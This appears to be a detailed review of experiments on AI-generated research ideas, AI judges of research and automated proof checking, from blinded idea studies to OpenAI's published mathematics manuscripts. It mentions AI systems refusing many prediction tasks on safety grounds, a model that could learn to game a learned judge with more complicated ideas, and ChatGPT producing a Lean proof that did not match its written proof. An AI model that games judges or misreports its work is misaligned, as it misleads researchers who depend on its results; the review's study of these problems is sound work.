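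Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, produced the competing ideas. For each of seven topics, such as factuality or coding, it received summaries of related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, but only about 200 were distinct. It then compared these in pairs over five rounds, and the ideas that won most often went to the reviewers. Si also picked a separate batch of the model's ideas by hand.

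Reviewers might have recognized the machine's writing, so a language model rewrote every idea in the same style, and Si checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the machine's were right half the time, no better than guessing. No reviewer received their own idea. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas | Machine ideas | Machine ideas chosen by Si |
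|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machine's ideas were rated more novel, and the difference is statistically significant whether each review, each idea or each reviewer counts as one data point. The difference in feasibility is small enough to be due to chance.

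The human ideas were fairly ordinary by their writers' own standards, while the machine's ideas were the winners of a large tournament. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. If each writer had written hundreds of ideas and submitted the one that sounded best, their novelty scores might have been higher too.

The reviewers also seem to have largely ignored feasibility when scoring ideas overall. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with their excitement scores but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation and 0 is none.

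The reviewers who scored the ideas didn't agree with each other much. Si and colleagues split them into two random halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at NeurIPS and 71.9% at ICLR, both machine-learning conferences. The idea reviewers had to imagine the results that reviewers of finished papers can see.

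### Carrying out the ideas

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) recruited 43 researchers who each carried out one idea. The researchers named their preferred topics, and each received a random idea from one of them without knowing whether a person or Claude had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas, and Claude had written 24.

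The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They spent 103 hours on average, with more on human ideas (113 hours) than on machine ideas (94 hours). They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Their pay alone comes to about $114,000, which helps explain why studies like this are rare.

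A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews. The next table compares the scores for the same 43 ideas before and after someone carried them out.

| | Human, before | Human, after | Change | Machine, before | Machine, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
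| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. After adjusting for the number of tests, Si and colleagues report *p*-values of 0.025 for novelty, 0.001 for excitement, 0.003 for effectiveness and 0.004 for the overall score. Differences this large would be rare if scores for both kinds of idea dropped equally.

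It is safer to conclude that the machine ideas lost their lead than that they ended up worse than the human ones. Their final averages are lower on every measure, but none of the differences is significant when each idea counts as one data point. Several become significant when each review counts separately, but four reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about machine ideas.

### Could something else explain the drop?

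Careless work by the researchers probably doesn't explain why the machine ideas' scores fell. Reviewers rated how faithfully each project followed its proposal, and the averages were nearly identical, at 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for machine ideas. They also gave the code the same average score in both groups.

Claude's ideas often called for large studies with human participants, and in six cases the researcher replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. One machine idea, for adapting a model's answers to different cultures, had impressed a reviewer because it promised ratings from native speakers. After a language model did the rating instead, another reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the answers had improved. The results hardly changed when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, so any unfair penalty from the replacements had little effect. The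 replacements also suggest that some machine ideas were less practical, since the instructions had asked for projects that someone could finish in three months and none of the human ideas needed this change.

It is harder to rule out that dropouts affected the result. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish. One had received an idea so vague that she had to invent the method herself, and the others reportedly left for personal reasons. People may be more likely to leave for personal reasons when a project is going badly, though it isn't obvious why this would make machine ideas look worse.

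Chance in which ideas were drawn probably accounts for some of the drop. Before anyone carried them out, the 24 machine ideas led the 19 human ones by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness. Across all the ideas in the first study, the lead was only 0.38 points, or 0.47 for the batch Si chose by hand. If the 24 ideas had happened to receive generous reviews, their scores would have fallen at the next review anyway. Removing all of that extra lead would cut the difference between the machine ideas' drop and the human ideas' drop from 1.83 to about 1.0. That is still a large difference on this scale, and on novelty the extra lead was close to zero.

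### What the proposals hadn't shown

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Reviewers of the proposals often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked, and scored it as though it would. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had worked, and they noticed problems that hardly anyone had raised before, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures of success, and high computing costs. Some problems came to light before the finished projects were reviewed. For example, one machine idea called for a set of ethical dilemmas that turned out not to exist.

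Differential Confidence Mapping, for example, was a machine idea for correcting the confidence that language models state, since they are often confident about wrong answers. The proposal was to write easier and harder versions of many questions, ask a model which of two questions it was more confident about, and combine its answers into a map of where it is confident. The map would then be used to correct the model's stated confidence on new questions. Reviewers gave the proposal 5.3 overall and 5.0 for expected effectiveness.

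Everything depends on the correction, but the proposal left that step open. It said to develop a method, perhaps by looking at nearby questions on the map. The researcher who carried out the idea therefore had to choose a formula, which was

*corrected confidence = stated confidence − e<sup>−αd</sup>*

Here *d* is the distance from the new question to the nearest point on the map, and *α* is a number the researcher tuned. The best values of *α* were 1,000 and 1,100. With *α* at 1,100, the confidence for a question at a distance of only 0.01 falls by a fraction of e<sup>−11</sup>, or less than 0.00002. The map therefore has almost no effect except on questions extremely close to one of its points.

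The results were what one would expect from that. A standard method that only rescales the model's stated confidence had the same accuracy as the new method, 81.4%, and matched confidence to accuracy slightly better. Asking the model each question several times and counting how often its answers agreed gave slightly higher accuracy. The new method was best only at choosing which questions to leave unanswered, and it was no longer best when *α* was 1,000. The reviewers' average for effectiveness fell to 2.3, and so did the overall score. Novelty rose slightly, from 6.0 to 6.3.

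The idea might have worked with a different formula. Only one person carried out each proposal, so nobody knows how much of a low score is due to the idea and how much to choices like this one. Still, the example shows that a proposal's weakest step can be easy to miss even when it is stated openly. A designer who had tried the correction on a few questions would have learned that it was the difficult part, whereas Claude wrote its proposals without trying anything. The human writers spent 5.5 hours on average and probably didn't run many experiments either, but they had years of experience with similar ones.

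Reviewers also underrated some ideas. One human proposal used several copies of a language model to check questions and answers, so that the system would behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. Reviewers gave the proposal 4.0 for expected effectiveness. When someone built the system, its accuracy on questions about dangerous topics fell to between 25% and 27%, about the same as guessing among four options. It lost only three percentage points on a test of general knowledge. The completed project scored 7.0 for effectiveness.

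### Overrating is different from ranking badly

The drop in the averages shows that reviewers expected too much of the machine ideas, but not that they ranked those ideas in the wrong order.

Si and colleagues also checked whether reviewers' scores for the ideas predicted how the ideas would rank after being carried out. The scores were poor predictors for both human and machine ideas. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 for machine ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. The strongest correlation was −0.32, for excitement about machine ideas, meaning that the machine ideas reviewers had first found more exciting tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

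These figures are rough. With so few ideas, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily show up as zero, and reviewers who barely agree with each other can't predict later scores very well. Still, a laboratory that tested the ideas in order of their ratings would have had a nearly flat discovery curve for both human and machine ideas. The study therefore offers no good evidence that outsiders rank machine ideas less accurately than human ones.

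Overrating machine ideas matters when they compete with human ideas for the same funding. Someone choosing projects by expected effectiveness would have favored the machine ideas, which averaged 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Once the projects were carried out, the machine ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. As with an overconfident designer, past results are a better guide than the ratings to how many ideas to take from each group.

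Selection may explain the overrating, since some of the ideas that won Claude's tournament may have won by sounding good. The human writers didn't filter their ideas this way. To test whether the drop comes from machine authorship or from the filtering, Claude could submit an idea chosen at random, or people could choose the most convincing of several hundred.

The studies don't compare people's judgment of their own ideas with their judgment of other people's. In the first study, nobody reviewed their own idea. In the second, none of the 43 researchers who carried out ideas had written any for the first study. Nine of the second study's 58 reviewers had written ideas for the first, so one of them could conceivably have received a project based on their own idea. The reviewers were outside judges of both the human and machine ideas, so a lack of design knowledge can't by itself explain why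 they overrated only the machine's. Asking the 49 writers to predict how well their own ideas would do, and comparing their predictions with the reviewers', would have tested the claim about designers.

### Authors who had already done the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used judges who knew the problem much better. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. They gave the main question of each paper to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use the web on its own. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write its own paper on the question. Members of the two teams then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

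The two agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One worked on how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other on how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The first paper scored 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the second scored 1, a strong rejection.

Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small datasets that were artificial or chosen by hand, got disappointing results and gave up on them. The second agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for couldn't exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

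These cases resemble the drop in the Stanford study because promising ideas led to poor papers. But in the Stanford study experienced people carried out the ideas, while here the agents ran their own experiments, so the ideas may have been better than the papers suggest.

The authors who did the grading knew almost as much as a designer would. They had spent months on the same question and had presumably learned which approaches fail and why. But they hadn't designed the agents' experiments, so they lacked a designer's knowledge of those experiments. This arrangement would be useful for testing the claim because it separates knowledge of the problem from knowledge of the particular experiment, which a designer normally gains together.

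But two papers are too few to settle the question. Kirgis and colleagues had no comparison group of equally skilled researchers who were new to the questions, so we can't tell whether the authors judged better than outsiders would have. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Several of the study's organizers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

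The AI reviewing tools that the agents consulted raised many of the authors' objections, but gave the most serious ones no more weight than minor complaints. The authors thought the hand-picked data was among the most damaging flaws. Perhaps people who have worked on a question know better which flaws are fatal. But the tools differ from the authors in many other ways, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the tools may simply reject most papers.

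The result doesn't depend much on how good the judges were, because both papers were clearly poor and exceeded the conference's page limit. The team repeated the second task with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which found more realistic data but made many of the same mistakes. The two case studies are informative, but they can't show how often agents fail at such work or how well authors judge it.

### Whether the drop persists with newer models

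The machine ideas in the Stanford studies came from a model released in June 2024. Newer models may write proposals that hold up better when carried out, or ones that are more convincing but hold up no better. Finding out which would require another round of ratings before and after execution.

In a January 2026 study, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues replaced the human researchers with a system that turns a written idea into code and runs it. The two tasks were to train a small language model faster and to find a better way of training a model on mathematics problems. Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each wrote 50 ideas per task and then wrote the code for them.

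Some of the ideas worked. The best of Sonnet's 50 mathematics ideas raised accuracy from 48.0% to 60.4%. When the models could see earlier results and try again over ten rounds, the best accuracy rose to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford course on the same task. On the other task, the best machine idea cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but human experts had cut it to 2.1 minutes.

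These results don't show whether the drop persists, because they are benchmark scores rather than reviewers' ratings from before and after, and we can't infer much about the typical idea from the best of 50. The system also doesn't need good judges, because a computer can test every idea. A chemist with ten compounds that each take weeks of work can't do that.

Other researchers still relied on the 2025 figures well into 2026. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) cites the drop as its reason for trying to improve ideas before anyone carries them out, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats the original study's scores. Neither citation is new evidence that the drop still occurs.

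The January study has one comparison between a designer and an outsider, though for carrying out ideas rather than judging them. When Sonnet wrote the code for its own mathematics ideas, 84% of them ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's ideas. On the other task, the figures were 90% and 78%. Sonnet may have understood its own proposals better, perhaps filling in steps that it hadn't written down. But GPT-5 was also less successful than Sonnet at getting its own ideas to run, so it may just be worse at this kind of programming. Having Sonnet write the code for GPT-5's ideas would help separate the two explanations.

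## Tests of language models as judges of research candidates

Paying researchers to carry out ideas is expensive, so a language model that could predict which ones will work would save a lot of money. Researchers have mostly tested whether models judge candidates better than people do. They have less often tested whether a model judges a candidate better if it generated that candidate itself.

### Predicting results before the experiment

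BrainBench, an early test from neuroscience, gave judges two versions of a recent journal abstract: the original and a coherent version with a changed result. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, report that 171 experts picked the original 63.4% of the time, while the language models averaged 81.4%. The human figure rose to 66.2% when only answers from people who rated their expertise on the topic highest were counted.

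The team took the version of the abstract to which a model assigned the higher probability as its choice, instead of asking it a question. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were also using the background and methods. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, so a high score may not require anything like a scientist's reasoning.

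BrainBench also shows the judge the true result next to a false one, whereas a chemist choosing what to test has no results to look at. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic task. The judge read descriptions of two competing methods from an AI conference paper, without their results, and had to pick the one that had won on most of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests). GPT-4.1, given summaries of related papers, picked the winner in 51.9% of pairs. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, it picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer ones.

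The team asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted conflicting answers as wrong. Random guessing would therefore have scored 25%, so 51.9% is well above chance. But most of the useful skill came from the extra training on the outcomes of thousands of earlier comparisons, and few researchers ever get that much feedback on their predictions.

The comparison with people is much smaller. On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system picked 29 winners, while panels of five researchers picked 22 by majority vote. Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic would have given 27, although choosing researchers by their scores on the same pairs overstates their skill. The researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The system was probably better than the panels, but a lead of seven pairs doesn't show that models judge research better than experts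 in general.

Models don't clearly beat experts at predicting the results of laboratory experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14% to 26% correctly, depending on the model, and experts about 20%. Many questions required a number or a written answer, so these scores aren't comparable with scores on tests that offer two options.

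The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict an outcome. They rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% for the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% for the most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. This could matter more to a laboratory than average accuracy, because a judge who knows which of her predictions to trust can skip those experiments. In BrainBench, the models' confidence did track their accuracy, but the team calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the text instead of asking the models how sure they were.

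The newest test is the closest to the chemist's problem. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents descriptions of real laboratory experiments and up to eight hours to rank the candidates in each by a measured outcome, such as the yield of a reaction. The agents could search the web and run simulations. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best adjusted average on the 100 public tasks, 0.478, but refused 56 of them, mostly on biological safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

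Such a judge would give the laboratory a discovery curve with a moderate slope, but the slope depends heavily on what the laboratory measures. Every agent scored at least 0.89 at ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions, but none scored above 0.07 at ranking them by the range of voltages they withstand. Astra scored no higher when set to think more, which made it run almost five times as long.

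The agents' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). A laboratory that asked several models would partly be getting the same opinion several times. These scores compare the agents with random ranking, so they don't show whether chemists would have done better.

### How memorized results could inflate the scores

A model that has read a paper can recall its result instead of predicting it. Even if the paper isn't in its training data, the model may have seen the result in a preprint or later article, and an agent with web access may find it during the test.

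Luo and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized abstracts by comparing how predictable each abstract was to a model with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Text that compresses badly but is very predictable to the model is probably memorized. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, for models with known training data, papers inside and outside that data gave similar values, so the check can miss papers that appeared only once or twice in the training data. They also found that the models did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier articles had more time to leak into the training data.

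Testing models on results published after their training data ended gives stronger protection against remembered answers. In each of Wen and colleagues' test pairs, at least one method appeared after GPT-4.1's training cutoff, and the system could retrieve only papers from before that cutoff. Sehwag and colleagues used papers published after March 2025 for the same reason. Old questions can't safely test newer models, whose training data may include the results. People can remember results too, so Wen and colleagues discarded three answers from researchers who had read about both methods.

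Unpublished results are safer still. Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 pairs drawn from ideas that Si and colleagues had paid researchers to carry out, and it judged 21 of them correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so always choosing the existing method would also have scored well if most of the new ideas failed.

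Tu and colleagues tested agents on 16 private tasks based on unpublished experiments, so memorized answers can't explain the results. On these tasks, 12 of the 13 agent setups ranked the candidates significantly better than chance. On the public tasks, the team hid the source papers' identities and forbade agents to look up the results. Agents that came across a source paper's name anyway didn't score detectably higher.

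### Whether generating a candidate helps a model judge it

In 2023, researchers used the term "generative AI paradox" for the idea that models can produce work they can't reliably assess. Newer models fit this idea only partly. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2026 in which model judges disagree with experts about novelty, compare ideas less well than experts do, and rate unsound ideas as sound. But current agents can rank unpublished experiments better than chance, and further training made GPT-4.1 a fairly good judge of AI methods.

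A separate question is whether a model judges its own candidates better than another's. A candidate can count as the model's own because the same model wrote it in an earlier session of which it has no record, or because the judge has the full record of the session that produced it, including searches and abandoned options. A chemist who proposed a hypothesis also remembers developing it, but an experimenter can have a model judge its own candidate without the record, or give the record to a different model.

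Most concern about a model judging its own work is about self-preference, the tendency to favor text it wrote. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B both to run their system for writing research proposals and to score the proposals. The system scored 14.0% higher than the best open-source rival and up to 5.9% higher than agents running on Claude and GPT models. Self-preference should have helped both sides in comparisons with rivals that also ran on Qwen, but it could have favored the new system over the Claude and GPT agents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can show self-preference, and say they validated their measures by cross-evaluation and manual annotation.

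Average scores also can't reveal design knowledge, which should show up in how well a model orders its own candidates.

*BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) varied how much the judge could see. The system receives two medical terms, such as heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes), and proposes how they are related, for example that one causes the other. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, writes the hypothesis, scores it out of 100, and revises it if the score is below a set threshold. In one version, the judging step could read everything the writing step had looked up and considered, and in the other it received only the hypothesis.

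The team gave the system literature from before 2024 and compared its answers with 177 relations published during 2024. With shared memory, 31% to 38% of its answers matched, depending on the threshold, compared with 18% to 26% with separate memory. The judge with shared memory could give specific advice, whereas the judge with separate memory tended to make general criticisms such as "insufficient evidence". But the shared-memory judge approved hypotheses after little more than one round at every threshold, and Yang and colleagues suspect that seeing its own reasoning made it overconfident. Similarly, a designer's knowledge could make her criticism more specific, while her attachment could make her overconfident.

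The benefit of judging was small even with shared memory. With no judging step, 33.9% of answers matched. Only one of the four thresholds clearly beat that, at 38.4%, which is eight more matches out of 177. GPT-4o-mini did better than any of these versions, at 43.4%, when the team simply gave it relevant articles. The study measured the final hypotheses, not the accuracy of the judge's scores, so the separate judge could have spotted bad hypotheses correctly and still given advice too vague to improve them.

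A more direct experiment would have a model score the same finished candidates with and without the record of how they came about. *TasteVal* (2026) already has most of what this experiment needs. In one of its tests, models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, some proposed by people and some by models, after reading about the earlier experiments in the same series and their results. Repeating the predictions without that history would show how much it helps. A second comparison could test the model that proposed an experiment against a different model with the same history, since any advantage the proposer still had couldn't come from the record.

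### When good candidates are rare

A judge's error rates can look low and still leave the laboratory with mostly bad candidates. Suppose a program writes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are valid. The judge accepts 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones, so she accepts 90 valid hypotheses and 990 invalid ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 she accepts, or about 8%, are valid. In general,

*share of accepted candidates that are valid = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)*

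where *p* is the share of all candidates that are valid, and *a* and *b* are the shares of valid and invalid candidates that the judge accepts.

This judge is still very useful, because the laboratory needs an average of 12 tests per success, compared with 100 if it tested at random. If 20% of the hypotheses in a batch were valid, 69% of those the same judge accepted would be valid.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when valid candidates are so rare. The judge classifies 90% of the hypotheses correctly, but someone who rejected all 10,000 would classify 99% correctly without identifying a single valid one.

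A second judge helps if she makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose she has the same error rates as the first judge, but her errors are independent of his, and she reviews the 1,080 hypotheses he accepted. She would keep 81 valid ones and 99 invalid ones, which raises the valid share to 45%. Using two language models as the judges would probably raise it less, given how much the agents in Tu and colleagues' study agreed with one another when they were wrong.

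### Why the top of a long list is overrated

A laboratory that can run only a few tests may pick the candidates with the highest scores instead of accepting or rejecting each one. The judge will have overrated some of these. If all the candidates were equally good, the judge's errors alone would determine which one scored highest.

Longer lists make the overrating worse. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the judge overrates the top-scored of 10 candidates by about 1.1 on average, and the top-scored of 1,000 by about 2.3. The winner's true quality also rises in this example, from about 1.1 above average to about 2.3, so the longer list is still worth having. But with either list, the winner is on average only half as far above the mean as its score suggests.

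Longer lists can make the top-ranked candidate worse if the judge occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose one useless candidate in 500 is worded in a way that earns it a near-perfect score. A list of 10 will rarely include such a candidate, but a list of 1,000 usually will, and it may well come first. Presentation could easily cause errors like this. When experts in Zhong and colleagues' study compared machine proposals with published human papers without knowing which were which, the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success.

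Training a model to please a judge is even more likely to exploit the judge's errors than using the judge to pick from a list. Wen and colleagues suggest using their predictor to reward models for writing better ideas. The predictor held up well in several checks; for example, adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did little to mislead it. But it favored complex and specialized methods, and its accuracy fell to about 61% on pairs where such a preference pointed to the wrong answer. A model rewarded by this predictor could learn to make its ideas more complicated instead of better.

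### Judging as the easy discoveries run out

The calculation with 10,000 hypotheses covers a single batch. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard model what happens when the process repeats in *NOVA* (2026). A program generates candidates, a judge accepts some, and the program learns from the accepted ones before it generates more. At any point, let *M* be the chance that the next candidate is valid and new, and *U* the chance that it is invalid. The rest are repeats of valid candidates already found. If the judge accepts a share *r* of valid candidates and *δ* of invalid ones, then

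*invalid candidates added for each new valid one ≈ δU / (rM)*

With the earlier numbers, the judge adds 0.1 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.01), or 11, invalid candidates for each new valid one. After the program has found the easier discoveries, *M* might fall from 1% to 0.1%. If nothing else changes, she then adds about 110 invalid candidates for each new valid one. To keep at least half of the additions valid, she could accept up to about 0.9% of invalid candidates at the start but only about 0.09% later. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap, because the program's own success makes a judge who was good enough at first inadequate.

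The formula assumes that the program draws each round's candidates independently and that the judge's decisions are also independent. It also assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any undiscovered valid candidate, and that each of these is unlikely to appear in a given round. The count of invalid candidates includes repeats. The trap also depends on the program not learning to produce fewer invalid candidates and on the judge not improving. These assumptions are simplifications, and the result was derived mathematically rather than measured in a real laboratory.

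If the judge accepts an invalid hypothesis and training rewards similar ones, the program will produce more of them. In the model, the same effect can also narrow the program's output toward candidates like its early successes, so that it never finds some valid ones it could originally have produced. Continually pulling the program back toward its starting behavior prevents this narrowing, but doesn't remove the invalid candidates already accepted.

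Avestimehr and colleagues also prove that the process will eventually find every valid candidate under certain conditions. The number of valid candidates must be finite, and the collection must start without invalid ones. The program must never lose a discovery, and each undiscovered candidate must keep a large enough chance of appearing. The judge must accept valid candidates at some minimum rate and never accept an invalid one. A formal proof checker can come close to never accepting an invalid candidate, but someone judging untested compounds can't.

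Even then, finding the discoveries can take a very long time. If a few valid candidates are much easier to generate than the rest, and the probability of generating the *j*th most likely one is proportional to *j*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *α* is greater than 1, then the number of candidates needed to find *D* distinct discoveries grows in proportion to *D*<sup>*α*</sup>. With *α* equal to 2, finding twice as many discoveries takes four times as many candidates. This also requires the shares of valid candidates generated and accepted to stay above some minimum.

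### Filtering candidates for human experts

When experts have too little time to review every candidate, a model can still help by discarding bad ones before anyone reads them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to make a model reject as many invalid mathematical proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting no more than a fixed share of valid ones, such as 5%. They call this one-sided because losing a rare valid proof is worse than asking an expert to read another invalid one.

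Their method, OSVerify, separates finding errors from confirming them, as Christiano proposed for software. A model reads the whole proof and then looks for possible errors in each half and each quarter, with the rest of the proof still available to it. A second step examines each proposed error 16 times, each time classifying it as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the largest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives, and the system rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

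Nie and colleagues found some support for Christiano's view that confirming an error is easier than finding one. They tested gpt-oss-120b, a model weak enough that the problems were hard for it. When it judged whole research-level proofs, it rated a random invalid proof as more suspect than a random valid one 68% of the time. When it judged specific proposed errors, it ranked a random serious one above a random one of the others 90% of the time.

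The table shows the share of invalid proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Voting means asking it about the whole proof 16 times. The last column shows the results after Nie and colleagues gave the second step extra training.

| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (student competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
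| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The Putnam100 results may be too favorable. The valid proofs were official solutions and the invalid ones came from language models, so a judge could improve its score by recognizing a machine's style. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same proofs they used to measure the results. Anyone using the method on new problems would have to set the threshold in advance, and might lose more than 5% of the valid proofs.

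The research-level results suggest that experts would still have to read many invalid proofs after filtering. If 1% of proofs were valid, experts would read 100 proofs for each valid one without a filter. With a filter that lost 5% of the valid proofs, they would read about 68 after voting and 45 after OSVerify, or 40 with the extra training. That saving is worthwhile, but mathematicians may still reasonably refuse to read 40 research proofs to find a correct one.

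With stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions still held after corrections. The team also combined the method with a system that writes proofs, and the combined system proved three open statements related to the Langlands program, a large project connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics.

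Experts still had to examine those three proofs. OSVerify passes a proof when it fails to confirm a serious error, but the proof may contain one that OSVerify never proposed. A filter of this kind also could not catch a compound that looks sensible but fails to bind.

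## Records of automated discovery systems in use

OSVerify can pass a bad proof because a language model decides whether each suspected error is real. A proof written in Lean needs no such judgment because a computer checks every step by fixed rules. Few discovery systems have such a strict check. The rest test candidates by running a program, doing a physical experiment or asking experts, and the room for mistakes grows roughly in that order.

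### Proofs that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

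Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. These results should be easy to judge, because a mathematician can run the Lean check without knowing how the model found the proof.

Even when Lean has checked a proof, a reviewer still has to read the formal statement. Suppose the problem is to show that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean statement is only that some even number is. Lean would then accept a proof that 4 = 2 + 2. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Comparing two statements is much less work than checking a long proof, but the reviewer has to know both Lean and the field.

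The written proof may also differ from the one in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the Lean proof passed even though the written proof was still wrong.

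Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI released that proof in September, separately from the 722 manuscripts. To control the first *m* derivatives of one function, the written proof uses the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in Lean needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

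OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalize and verify it, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Mathematicians have needed much longer to understand the proof and were still trying to follow it seven weeks after the release.

### Manuscripts without a formal proof

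More than half of the October results had no Lean proof, so expert readers have to check whether they are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

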